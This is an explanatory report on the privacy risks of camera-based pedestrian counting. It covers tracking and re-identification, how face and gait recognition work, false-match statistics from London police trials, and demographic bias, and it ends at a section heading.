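# Privacy risks of cameras that detect and count pedestrians in public spaces, including facial and gait recognition

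## What does a camera that counts pedestrians record, and when does it identify anyone?

A pedestrian-counting camera is a street camera connected to software that detects and counts the people in its images. Some are purpose-built sensors on lamp posts, and others are ordinary traffic cameras that a city installed years earlier to watch for jams and crashes. Planners want only the number of people per place and per hour, but to get it, the system captures images of everyone in view. The images may show faces, clothes and ways of walking, along with the place and time. Whether the system can identify anyone depends on how much of this information it keeps and what it compares the information with.

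Transport departments are the main users of cameras that count pedestrians. *Synthesis of Automated Pedestrian Data Collection Technologies* (Haddad, Macias and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Texas Department of Transportation, lists the usual reasons for counting, which are to decide where a road needs a crossing or a signal, check whether a new one made walking safer, and work out how many people a dangerous junction puts at risk. The review surveyed 194 experts, of whom 63 replied. Passive infrared sensors were the most common tool (37% of respondents), ahead of automated video (21%), but most agencies with automated video had adopted it only in 2020 or later.

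New York City's transport department, NYC DOT, began testing camera sensors in 2023. Its older methods were expensive, covered only a single day, or both, according to the City of New York's *Street Activity Sensors* page. NYC DOT (2026) announced in June that it would expand from 20 locations to about 100 to evaluate street redesigns and use near misses to find dangerous spots before crashes happen. Researchers also count pedestrians, often with cameras that others installed for other purposes.

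### Cameras against other counters

A passive infrared sensor detects the body heat of people passing a fixed point. It is cheap, runs on batteries and takes no picture. It cannot tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, and it may count two people walking side by side as one. In field tests, the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program compared these sensors with hand counts from video. Its *Combined Findings from Phases 1 and 2* reports that the sensors undercounted by 10% on average, but the correction varied by product, with one needing its counts multiplied by 1.04 and another by 1.37.

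A phone looking for a network sends out short radio messages called probe requests, and a Wi-Fi counter tallies the phones it detects this way. In *RateCount* (2025), a Wi-Fi count of people in an atrium closely followed a camera's count. But a sensor's range shifts, phones differ in how often they send probe requests, and *Trends in urban flows* (2025) shows that estimating the number of people from these signals requires several assumptions. Many phones now also send made-up addresses that change over time, which *Wireless Crowd Detection for Smart Overtourism Mitigation* (2024) tries to get around by comparing other contents of the messages. Wi-Fi counting can threaten privacy even without pictures, because a phone's real hardware address singles out one device and so, usually, one person. For this reason, *Towards more reliable public transportation Wi-Fi Origin-Destination matrices*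 (2025) treats even encrypted addresses as personal data under European law.

Thermal cameras form an image from heat. LiDAR scans a scene with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points showing where surfaces are. The US Federal Highway Administration tested both at its own crossings and found that the thermal sensors performed better overall (*Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Detection and Volumetric Data*, 2025). Both worked at night, but neither detected everyone in a group of three pedestrians.

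Cities sometimes choose sensors other than video cameras because they seem more private. Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGait*, tested this assumption by recording 199 people in a laboratory with eight kinds of sensor at once, including thermal cameras, LiDAR, radar and Wi-Fi. They found considerable identification risks in sensors regarded as privacy-friendly. The recognition methods did much worse when the same person came back for another session, so the laboratory result probably overstates what an operator could do in a street today. It still undermines the idea that replacing the camera with another sensor solves the privacy problem.

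Video remains appealing because one camera covers a whole junction, distinguishes pedestrians from cyclists and cars, and detects people who cross in the middle of the block. It also leaves footage that a person can use to check the count.

### From image to count

In *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems*, Zuo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 936 of New York's public traffic cameras to study how the city's congestion charge affected its streets. Their software took a snapshot from each camera every half hour. Operators can turn and zoom many of these cameras, so the software first discarded snapshots taken when a camera was pointing away from its usual view.

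The remaining images went to a detector, a neural network trained on thousands of hand-marked street scenes to recognize people, cars, trucks and bicycles from above. For each object, the detector produced a box (four numbers giving its position and size), a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software dropped every box with a score below 0.35 and counted the rest by label. The database stored one row per image, containing the camera, the time, four counts and a code for the viewpoint. Zuo and colleagues averaged these rows over weeks and found that weekday pedestrian numbers inside the charging zone were up by an average of 4.0% across January, March and April 2025, but down 4.4% in February.

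A snapshot gives the number of people in view at one instant. A series of snapshots may include the same person several times if they are waiting for a bus, and miss someone who runs across between two of them. To count how many people pass, the software has to follow each person from frame to frame and register when they cross a line the operator has drawn on the image. NYC DOT (2023) uses such count lines in its sensors and notes that placing them well takes some expertise.

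A system can also count pedestrians without detecting individuals. In *Privacy Preserving Crowd Monitoring*, Chan, Liang and Vasconcelos (2008) split a crowd into regions of people moving in the same direction, measured simple properties of each region as a whole, and trained a statistical model to estimate the number of people from those properties, without drawing a box around any single person. They tested the method on 2,000 frames containing 49,885 pedestrian instances.

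### Detection, counting, tracking, re-identification, identification

These operations build on one another, and vendors and officials tend not to distinguish them clearly. In practice, the operations differ in what information the system has to keep.

| Operation | What it establishes | What the system must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Where there are people in one image | The image, for as long as processing takes |
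| Counting | How many people there are, or how many crossed a line | A number with a place and a time |
| Tracking | Which detections in one camera's video belong to the same person | Each person's positions and a temporary number, at least until they leave the view |
| Re-identification | Whether this unnamed person appeared earlier, or at another camera | A description of every past passer-by who might return |
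| Identification | Who the person is | Records of known people, with names or some other link to them |

Many current systems track people. NYC DOT planned to collect turning movements, speeds, near misses and paths of travel in its 2023 pilot, all of which require following a person or vehicle across the scene. The department discards the video at once and describes the remaining data as anonymous. That is a fair description of a path across a junction with no face or name attached, but the path still records one person's walk, which an hourly total does not.

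*CityOS* (Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a design for software that would control what applications can do with street sensors, instead grades risk by how widely data is combined across time and place. Using data only where and when it is captured is the least risky, and accumulating it at one place over time is riskier. Linking data across places is the most dangerous because it can reconstruct a person's movements. The two scales mostly agree, but a tracker that stores every path at one corner for years moves up the CityOS scale while staying in the same row of the table.

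### The New York study

*Patterns of Urban Foot Traffic Dynamics* (Dobler, Vani and Dam, 2019) used only the first two operations to measure how foot traffic in Manhattan rises and falls over the day. The images came from an existing NYC DOT network, which then had about 700 cameras and whose images the agency publishes. Each camera delivered roughly one frame a second at 240 by 352 pixels, about a twenty-fifth of the pixels in a full-HD frame. A program downloaded one image from one camera, counted the pedestrians, discarded the image and moved on to the next camera, returning to the first after about 80 seconds. It ran from 28 June to 11 September 2017. Excluding rainy days left 31 weekdays and 9 weekend days.

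The detector was Faster R-CNN, a neural network that proposes regions of an image likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. For training, the team marked 16,022 pedestrians by hand in 3,918 daytime images from 17 cameras. They also marked 41,449 examples of things that were not pedestrians, because many things on a busy street can confuse a detector. They tested the trained detector on 286 daytime and nighttime images from three cameras, in which they had marked every pedestrian. In the test, 92% of the boxes the detector drew contained a pedestrian (precision), but it found only 43% of the pedestrians present (recall).

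That would be a poor result for a headcount, but it can be good enough for a trend if the detector misses a steady share of people. Suppose 100 people are in view at eleven o'clock and 200 at noon. At 43% recall the detector finds 43 and then 86. Adding the false boxes that go with 92% precision brings the totals to about 47 and 93, so the second is still double the first. To check that the share was steady, the study plotted hand counts against detector counts for three cameras, and the points fell along straight lines. The slope differed from camera to camera, so one corner's raw count is a poor guide to another's, and the study rescaled each camera's series before comparing their shapes.

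The detector was checked on only three of hundreds of cameras, and the share of people it detects varies with conditions. It missed more people after sunset. NYC DOT reported trouble with crowds in its own later sensors, and a detector that misses people in crowds will understate the peaks that planners care about. Still, the sun never set before 7 p.m. during the study, and the pattern that Dobler and colleagues found was large and regular. Weekday counts peaked at 9 a.m., at lunchtime and at 5 p.m. Counts climbed steadily instead on weekends, and also on the Fourth of July and Labor Day, though both fell on weekdays. *Patterns of Urban Foot Traffic Dynamics* also reports that counts near the Staten Island Ferry jumped in time with the ferry schedule.

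The researchers took privacy seriously and set out their protections one by one:

- The images were coarse. Dobler and colleagues state that the resolution "does not allow for the extraction" of identifying information, including by facial or gait recognition, and that it is too low for reading licence plates.
- The detector shrank the image data further as it worked, and it did not rely on features that could match one detection to another.
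- There was no tracking within a camera and no matching between cameras.
- The program deleted all but about one image in 1,000, which the team kept for accuracy checks.
- They published more than two years after collecting the data, so that nobody's recent whereabouts could be in it.

The strongest of these protections are the ban on tracking and matching and the deletion of images, both choices about what the researchers would do and keep. But if the loop took in all 700 cameras every 80 seconds, it fetched some 750,000 images a day, and keeping one in 1,000 meant storing about 750 street scenes daily. The two-year delay protects against someone using the publication to find a person, although the published results were already aggregates.

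The claim about faces and gait is different because it concerns what anyone could do with such images. The paper supports it with enlarged pictures of pedestrians from the feed but describes no attempt to recognise anyone in them. Whether the claim holds depends more on recognition methods than on this study. It still matters after 2019 because Turkcan, Tavori and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Analysis of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, found that 770 of the network's 910 cameras still delivered images of 352 by 240 pixels.

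The researchers' deletions don't stop anyone else from saving images, because the feeds are public. The artist Morry Kolman built a website that lets people take "selfies" with them. He told NBC New York that the images refresh about every two seconds and that anyone can load them like any other picture online. The city responded with a cease-and-desist letter, which Kolman held up to a traffic camera, according to 404 Media's *Traffic Camera 'Selfie' Creator Holds Cease and Desist Letter*.

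### How recognition works, in small numbers

To identify people by name in street images, software would turn each face or body into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that two images of the same person get similar numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example.

For example, a gallery might hold the embeddings of three known people: Ann (1, 0), Ben (0.8, 0.6) and Cara (0, 1). A camera records a passer-by whose embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The system scores the passer-by's similarity to each person by multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the two products. Ann scores 0.60, Ben 0.96 and Cara 0.80. The system reports a match with Ben if the operator has set the threshold at 0.9, but no match if the threshold is 0.97.

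If the passer-by is a stranger who looks like Ben, the system does the same arithmetic. Some record always scores highest, whoever walks past, so only the threshold can stop the system from matching a stranger to someone in the gallery. A street camera's search is called open-set because most passers-by are not in the gallery.

It is also why rank-1 accuracy, which developers often quote, can mislead. To measure it, a tester takes, say, 100 people who are all in the gallery and counts how often the right record comes top. If that happens 95 times, rank-1 accuracy is 95%. The test includes no strangers, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system would mistake one for Ben.

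The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that end in a declared match. Even a small rate can produce many false matches, because a search compares each passer-by with every record in the gallery. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the gallery holds 500 people and 10,000 people who are not in it walk past in a day, each of them has about a 39% chance of matching somebody, so there would be about 3,900 false matches a day. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which is a simplification. At a rate of 1 in a million, the same camera would produce about five false matches a day. If five people from the gallery also walked past and the system caught four of them, nearly half of its alerts would then be correct.

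Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the people it is looking for. A false match rate means little without the true match rate at the same threshold and the sizes of the gallery and the crowd.

### Singling someone out without a name

The same comparison works without names. Instead of a gallery of known people, a system can use embeddings of everyone who passed the camera last month, each stored under a serial number. This is called re-identification. Record 4,817 might show that someone passes the camera at 7:50 on weekdays, usually with a pushchair, and goes into a clinic across the road on Thursday evenings. A shop could refuse this person entry, or a guard could follow them, without learning who they are. One outside fact, such as a neighbour's knowledge of who pushes a pushchair down that street at that time, would be enough to link the whole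 record to a name.

Cavicchioli and colleagues warn that even when faces are blurred, people can often be re-identified by gait, body shape, clothing or patterns of time and place, especially when an operator retains the data or links it across locations. They conclude that anonymisation cannot justify sending everything to a central store. Wi-Fi counters that hash phone addresses have the same problem, because a scrambled code that stays the same from day to day can still be used to track one phone.

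Even a bare count can single someone out if it covers a small enough place and time. A count of three hundred people an hour on a Midtown corner describes a crowd, but a count of one at four in the morning outside a building with a single tenant can reveal that tenant's movements. Dobler and colleagues grouped their counts into 15-minute intervals to reduce noise and restricted their results to Manhattan partly because the crowds there gave them enough data. Both choices incidentally kept individuals from standing out in the counts, but a counter on a quiet residential street would need deliberate safeguards to do the same.

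## How can a face in street video be matched to a name?

To name a passer-by from street video, software must match the person's face to a stored picture that is already labelled with a name. It is hard to get a usable picture of someone who walks past without looking at the camera, and to choose a similarity threshold that pictures of two different people almost never reach.

### From video frame to match

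*A survey of facial recognition techniques* (Bahjat, 2025) divides facial recognition into finding the face, extracting its features and comparing them with stored ones. Live video needs a few more steps between these.

The software first runs a face detector, which works much like the pedestrian detector in the New York study but draws boxes around faces. Mansfield (2023) explains in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that a live system has to answer within seconds, while the person is still nearby, and may have to skip some faces or frames to keep up with a crowd. That study, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, tested the software that London's police use. Operators aim the camera at a short stretch of pavement, the "zone of recognition", where faces are large and sharp enough to search. The software can't search for someone walking the other way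 because the video doesn't show their face.

The software then aligns each face. It finds a few landmarks, usually the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates, scales and crops the image until they sit in standard positions, often in a square of 112 by 112 pixels. This removes most of the effect of head tilt and distance from the camera, but it can't restore the hidden half of a face turned sideways. Bahjat lists badly placed landmarks as one cause of failure.

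Video also gives the software many images of the same face. Someone who takes three seconds to cross the zone, filmed at 10 frames a second, leaves about 30 pictures of their face, many of them showing blur, a blink or a turned head. The software can pick the sharpest and most frontal image, or compare them all and keep the best result. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a system that groups consecutive frames of one person into an "appearance" and logs the highest-scoring match for it. More frames make it easier to find a listed person, but they also increase the chance of wrongly matching a stranger to someone on the list, so testers count errors per person walking past rather than per image. The New York counting program, which took one image per camera every 80 seconds, would not have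 had several images of the same face to choose from.

A neural network then turns the aligned image into an embedding, commonly a list of 512 numbers. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs, which do not have to include the people in the gallery. An operator can therefore add a new person with a single picture and no further training.

The software usually compares two embeddings by computing their cosine similarity, which is the sum of products from the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, divided by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The embeddings in the example all had length 1, so the division would have made no difference.

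Each vendor scores similarity on its own scale, so test results for a threshold on one product don't apply to another. The default threshold in NEC's software is 0.6, Corsight's has run at 55 in some police deployments, and Amazon reports percentages that are not probabilities. Essex Police promised a setting of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts balanced across ethnic groups. But as a campaign group pointed out in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, that figure came from tests of NEC's software, and the force was using Corsight's.

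No score threshold perfectly separates one person from another. When Mansfield searched with ordinary photographs of volunteers, the highest score between two unrelated people was 0.653, but in 13 of about 4,000 searches the right person scored lower than that, mostly because of glasses or shadows over the eyes. A pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is in the normal range for two pictures of one person.

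When a score clears the threshold, the system raises an alert and a person compares the two pictures. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) say in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. Searches of recorded images often use no threshold at all. The software returns a ranked list of candidates, and an operator picks one or none. Face recognition researchers pointed out in evidence to the UK Parliament that the operator makes the identification in these searches.

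People are not very good at matching faces. Error rates reached 32.5% and 34% on two standard tests of judging whether two photographs show the same person, according to the University of Reading. Checking facial recognition alerts may be harder still, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most alike. Trained officers may do better than the public, but in London the check has failed at least once. In February 2024 a live camera wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, and officers held him for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest although he showed them several identity documents, the South West Londoner reports.

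### The gallery decides who can be named

A search can return only people whose photographs are in the gallery. The same camera and software may therefore name almost no one on a street or most of the people there, depending on whose photographs the gallery contains.

For live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police draw up a small new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment and delete it afterwards. The software computes an embedding for every passer-by, and the force says it deletes the embedding at once if there is no match. For searches after the event, the force compares images from CCTV, phones or members of the public with part of its store of custody photographs, which covers people it has arrested. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, police can also run a suspect's picture through passport or immigration databases, which include many people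 who have never been arrested.

The broadest collections of reference faces come from the web. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks and sells searches of them, mainly to police. PimEyes offers a face search engine to the public. Both return pages where similar faces appear, and the name can then come from a staff directory, a club newsletter or a friend's tagged photograph.

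The New York Times showed in April 2019 that a small home-made collection of photos can be enough to match a face to a name. Its journalists collected photos of people who worked near Bryant Park in Manhattan, mostly from employers' websites, and ran one day of footage from the park's public cameras through Amazon's commercial face recognition service. The cameras were there to show people whether the lawn was open. According to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the journalists used three cameras, the service detected 2,750 faces in nine hours, and the work cost $60. The same person may have been detected many times, and the $60 almost certainly doesn't include the journalists' time.

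The service returned several possible identifications. The newspaper described one in detail, that of a professor at a nearby college of optometry. A camera had filmed him largely from the side on his way to lunch with a job candidate, which a person might reasonably want to keep private. His similarity score was 89%. Amazon replied that customers should use a threshold of at least 99% when identifying people or protecting public safety. None of the matches, right or wrong, reached that threshold.

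At Amazon's recommended setting, the experiment would have named nobody. That is somewhat reassuring about automated use, but less so about a determined individual. Police who stop people in the street must keep wrong matches rare, whereas a stalker, a private detective or a reporter can check each name on a short list of possible matches. The newspaper thought the city's traffic cameras were probably too coarse for effective face recognition.

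Someone can also search old footage against a gallery compiled after the recording. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory saved video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff, where an estimated 132,000 members of the public and about 400 volunteers walked past the cameras. In 2026 it ran the same video through a different company's software and compared the faces with some 180,000 custody photographs. The analysts needed only the volunteers' results and discarded the rest, but nothing technical prevented a search of everyone in the video.

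### How many strangers will match?

Let f be the false match rate and N the number of photographs in the gallery. A stranger gets through one comparison without a false match with probability 1 − f, and through all N with probability (1 − f)^N, again treating the comparisons as independent. The chance that at least one photograph matches the stranger is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million and N is 10,000, the result is 0.00995, or about 1%. If 470,000 people walk past, the camera will raise about 4,700 false alerts. When the result is this small, it is nearly equal to N × f, so a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts.

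Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police mounted live facial recognition cameras on lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London, and switched them on for 24 operations while officers monitored the feeds remotely. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Of those arrests, 37 were for breaches of court-imposed conditions. The Met also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, but it gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so it is unknown how much the cameras contributed to the fall. The force plans to use such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London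 police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

The Met reports one false alert in the whole pilot, compared with the 4,700 in the calculation. The formula is sound, and the difference comes from f, the false match rate per comparison. If the watchlist held 10,000 photographs (the Met gives no number for Croydon), the software made about 4.7 billion comparisons and produced one false alert. With only one event to go on, the true rate could easily be five times higher, but it is clearly far below one in a million.

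Independent tests partly support this. Mansfield's team had volunteers walk among the crowds past police cameras in Oxford Street, Piccadilly Circus and Cardiff, and later ran the video against a watchlist. At NEC's default threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 photographs on the watchlist, the software found 89% of the listed people and raised a false alert for about one unlisted person in 6,000. That corresponds to an f of about one in 60 million and would have meant about 80 false alerts in Croydon. An earlier version of the software, tested with a watchlist less than half as long, found 72% of listed people and wrongly flagged one person in 1,000.

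But the Met says it typically sets the threshold at 0.64, and at that level Mansfield saw no false alerts, even with 178,000 photographs. The test consisted of only about 4,000 walks, however, so its result is statistically compatible with up to about 20 false alerts in a crowd the size of Croydon's. The pilot's single false alert is within that range.

A stricter threshold also misses more of the people the system should recognise, as the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of Corsight's software shows most clearly. The test used the same volunteers and video. The last column below applies the measured rates to a crowd the size of Croydon's, although the Met's system comes from NEC.

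| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts in about 4,000 walks, with 180,000 photographs | Expected false alerts for 470,000 people, with 18,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | about 570 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | about 250 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | about 80 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | about 24 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | too few to estimate |

Raising the match threshold from 45 to 60 removes 24 of every 25 false alerts but misses another seven of every hundred people on the watchlist. Most police forces would accept that trade-off, since a missed person may well walk past again.

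The number of false alerts reported elsewhere is also low, sometimes suspiciously so. Essex Police scanned more than 353,000 faces at a threshold of 55 and reported 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false positives, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). At the laboratory's rates, scanning that many faces would produce about 60 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs and about six with 1,800. A very short watchlist could explain the absence of false positives, but so could the way they were counted, because a force learns that an alert was false only when somebody checks. Officers approached people after 143 of the 173 alerts and presumably judged the other 30 from the pictures or never reached the person.

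"False alert rate" can also mean either the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert or the share of alerts that are false. The Met scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported ten false alerts, which it gives as 0.0003% of faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The South West Londoner divides by alerts instead and gets a rate that fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. A pedestrian wondering about the risk of a mistaken stop needs the rate per face scanned, while an officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert.

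Neither figure covers people whom the system recognised correctly and police stopped but did not arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 stops don't count as false alerts. The campaign group Big Brother Watch made a similar objection to the Met's annual figures, saying that most people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest.

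The Met says no one has ever been arrested because of a false alert from its live cameras. Campaigners cite a man wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, according to SC Media. Both statements may be true, because the Met's statement covers only live cameras, and a search of recorded footage can also produce a wrong match.

Cameras with a low false alert rate may still find no one. In a £320,000 trial by the British Transport Police, who cover the railways, cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

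### Laboratory accuracy and street accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known ranking of face recognition software. According to the University of Reading, the top 16 algorithms currently miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find when the false positive rate is held at 0.3%. NIST tests largely with still photographs of people facing a camera, such as police mugshots and border photographs, and sets the threshold for searches of very large galleries. In Croydon, a false positive rate of 0.3% would have meant about 1,400 false alerts, so live systems need stricter settings than those used in the NIST ranking.

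In Mansfield's tests, the NEC software ranked the right person first among about 178,000 others in every search that used a still photograph, including selfies and phone pictures taken outdoors. With video of the same volunteers, it found only 89% at the 0.6 threshold. This was partly because the still searches had no threshold to clear, but street conditions mattered too. The software missed more people when the zone of recognition was crowded, because taller pedestrians hid shorter ones. In the Corsight test, the share found ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

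All five test days were bright and sunny, and several volunteers wore hats or sunglasses. The researchers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. Pedestrians often do, so the 89% figure may overstate how well the system would work on the street. Faces only a few pixels wide are even harder to match.

### Whose faces the software gets wrong

A 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that they misidentified Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones, according to the South West Londoner. Software has improved since then, but current tests still show the pattern, mainly at low thresholds.

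At a threshold of 40, with a list of 180,000 photographs, Corsight's software raised a false alert on 10.2% of walks by Black women, 3.1% of walks by Black men and about 0.3% of walks by white people of either sex. The rate was 5.5% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.9% for those over 41. At a threshold of 50, the rate was 2.7% for Black women and zero for white volunteers. With a shorter list of 18,000 photographs, the software would still raise a false alert for about one Black woman in 375, above the limit of one in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests. The National Physical Laboratory judged the software inequitable at a threshold of 50 and equitable at 55 and above.

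The conclusion at 55 rests on only seven false alerts, triggered by three volunteers, a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The laboratory's averages imply that the woman triggered five of the seven, so the software mistook her for somebody on the list on about half of her ten walks. Mansfield found a similar outlier in the still-photograph searches, a volunteer who scored above 0.6 against five different people, and could not explain it. Using one average false match rate for everybody gives roughly the right total but hides people like these, who could be stopped repeatedly by a system that almost never errs.

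The share of people on the watchlist who are found varies less between groups. Mansfield measured 83% for volunteers under 20 and 93% for those aged 42 and over, and attributed the gap partly to height and to crowding on the day the teenagers took part. Differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant at a threshold of 0.6. Below 0.6, significantly more Black volunteers than white or Asian volunteers had false alerts, and Mansfield advised police to keep the threshold at 0.6 or above.

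The largest gap in error rates between demographic groups came from software that British police already used. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database for matches to recorded images. At a lower threshold, 0.04% of searches with a white person's face returned a false match, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the gap earlier (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

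Officials replied that operators catch such errors. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* expresses confidence that police training and procedures protect the public from the bias, and reports that the police inspectorate had been asked to look into it. People often fail to match unfamiliar faces, so that confidence needs evidence. The Home Office also said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a second press report in the AI Incident Database. In November 2026 it was still promising that forces could begin to use it the following year.

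Eight of the ten false alerts from the Met's live facial recognition cameras in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Big Brother Watch called the proportion disturbing. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Ten cases are a small sample, but they still provide some evidence. If Black people made up 40% of those who walked past, about three times their share of London's population, there would be only about a 1% chance that eight or more of ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met's reply would be easier to accept if it published the ethnic makeup of the people who walk past its cameras, or at least an estimate.

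A false match usually pairs people of the same sex and similar ethnicity, so a watchlist with a high proportion of Black men will produce more false alerts for Black men in the street, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The National Physical Laboratory's tests avoided this effect by using equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, but the makeup of a real watchlist depends on whom the police are looking for.

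## How can a person be recognised by the way they walk or by body shape?

Face recognition works poorly when a pedestrian walks away from the camera, covers their face or is so far away that the face fills only a few pixels. Researchers proposed gait recognition for these cases. A body covers far more pixels than a face, a camera can film it from any side, and the person doesn't have to cooperate or even know they are being filmed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) dates the first experiments, which had at most ten walkers, to the early 1990s. A programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, later produced larger datasets, and neural networks have since replaced the hand-designed methods of that period.

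Almost every gait recognition system uses the outline of the body as well as its movement, and some of the newest use colour pictures, which include clothes and hair. This matters for privacy because even a single photograph shows a person's body and clothes.

### From a walk to a list of numbers

The software first detects a pedestrian and tracks them through the video, as a counting system might. A neural network then turns each frame into a silhouette, with white pixels for the person's body and black pixels for everything else. This removes colour, texture and facial features, along with much of the detail inside the outline, such as an arm held in front of the chest.

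Next, the software scales each silhouette to a standard size, usually 64 pixels high and 44 wide, so that people appear the same size at any distance from the camera. This removes a person's height but keeps their proportions. Thirty such frames, a common length for training, contain 84,480 pixels, the same number as one 352-by-240 image from a New York traffic camera.

The software still has to combine the frames. Before neural networks, a popular way to do this was the gait energy image, the average of the aligned silhouettes over a walking cycle (from one step of the left foot to the next step of the left foot). For N silhouettes, the value at position (x, y) is:

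G(x, y) = [B₁(x, y) + B₂(x, y) + … + B_N(x, y)] / N

B₁(x, y) is 1 if the pixel at (x, y) belongs to the body in the first frame and 0 if it doesn't, and the other frames are labelled the same way. Averaging these values over a walking cycle of 30 frames gives 1 for a pixel in the middle of the torso, which belongs to the body in every frame, and 0.4 for a pixel that a swinging foot covers in 12 frames. This produces one grey picture with a solid trunk and blurred arms and legs, and a longer stride leaves a wider blur. Averaging reduces the effect of silhouettes with a piece missing, but it also discards the order of the frames, so the picture would be the same if the film ran backwards.

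GaitSet, a neural network from 2019, does something similar with learned features. It processes each silhouette separately and keeps the highest value of each feature across all frames, so the order of the frames still makes no difference. Later networks have many more layers and process neighbouring frames together, so they can use movement. Most also divide the body into horizontal strips and compute features for each strip. The result is an embedding, which the software compares with those in a gallery, as it does with faces.

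Developers train such a network on recordings of people filmed several times each. For each walk, the software measures the distance from its embedding to that of another walk by the same person, and to that of a walk by someone else. A common penalty is the first distance minus the second, plus a margin of 0.3, or zero if the result is negative. Distances of 0.9 and 1.0 give a penalty of 0.2, while distances of 0.5 and 1.0 give none. Training adjusts the network until the penalties are small.

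Training a gait recognition system usually requires somebody to label which recordings show the same person, which takes a lot of work. *Learning Gait Representation from Massive Unlabelled Walking Videos* (2022) describes a network that learned from walking videos without identity labels. It found the right person in 16.6% of searches on a large street dataset, which is poor compared with systems trained on labelled recordings but better than some early methods that used labels.

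Recent work mostly uses large models built for other purposes. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models*, used an image-generating model to produce extra silhouette sequences of each person, but only during training, so searches took no longer. Zhan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SilLang*, converted the outline of each silhouette, and its changes between frames, into input for a language model. Other groups have stopped using silhouettes. BigGait (2024), for example, feeds colour video into DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and learns to mask the background and smooth away the texture of clothes.

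### What the street datasets show

For years researchers tested gait recognition mainly in laboratories. On CASIA-B, a widely used dataset of 124 people walking past 11 camera positions, the GaitSet model identified the right person in 95% of searches when people walked normally. Two larger datasets come from ordinary surveillance cameras. GREW contains 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras in public places, and Gait3D has 4,000 people filmed by 39 cameras in a supermarket. GaitSet identified the right person in 46.3% of searches on GREW and 36.7% on Gait3D.

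Accuracy then rose quickly. Xiong's group reached 81.2% on GREW and 78.3% on Gait3D in 2025, and Zhan and colleagues reached 81.2% and 78.4% in 2026. But the highest GREW figure in the 2026 comparison, 82.8%, came from a large version of GLGait, a 2024 network. Silhouette methods have gained little on these two datasets since 2024.

About 80% is still remarkable, because the GREW test involves 6,000 people who weren't in the network's training data, and the network works from black-and-white outlines. But such tests are easier than a street search in several ways. Developers train and test on video from the same collection, so the network has already adapted to its cameras. The original GREW video is full HD, far sharper than the feed from New York's traffic cameras. In Gait3D, the gallery of recordings to be searched holds about five other walks by each person, and the software needs to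 match only one of them.

The largest advantage is that everyone the software searches for is in the gallery. Like rank-1 figures for faces, these figures therefore leave out strangers, who make up most of a street crowd.

### Clothes, bags, camera angle and darkness

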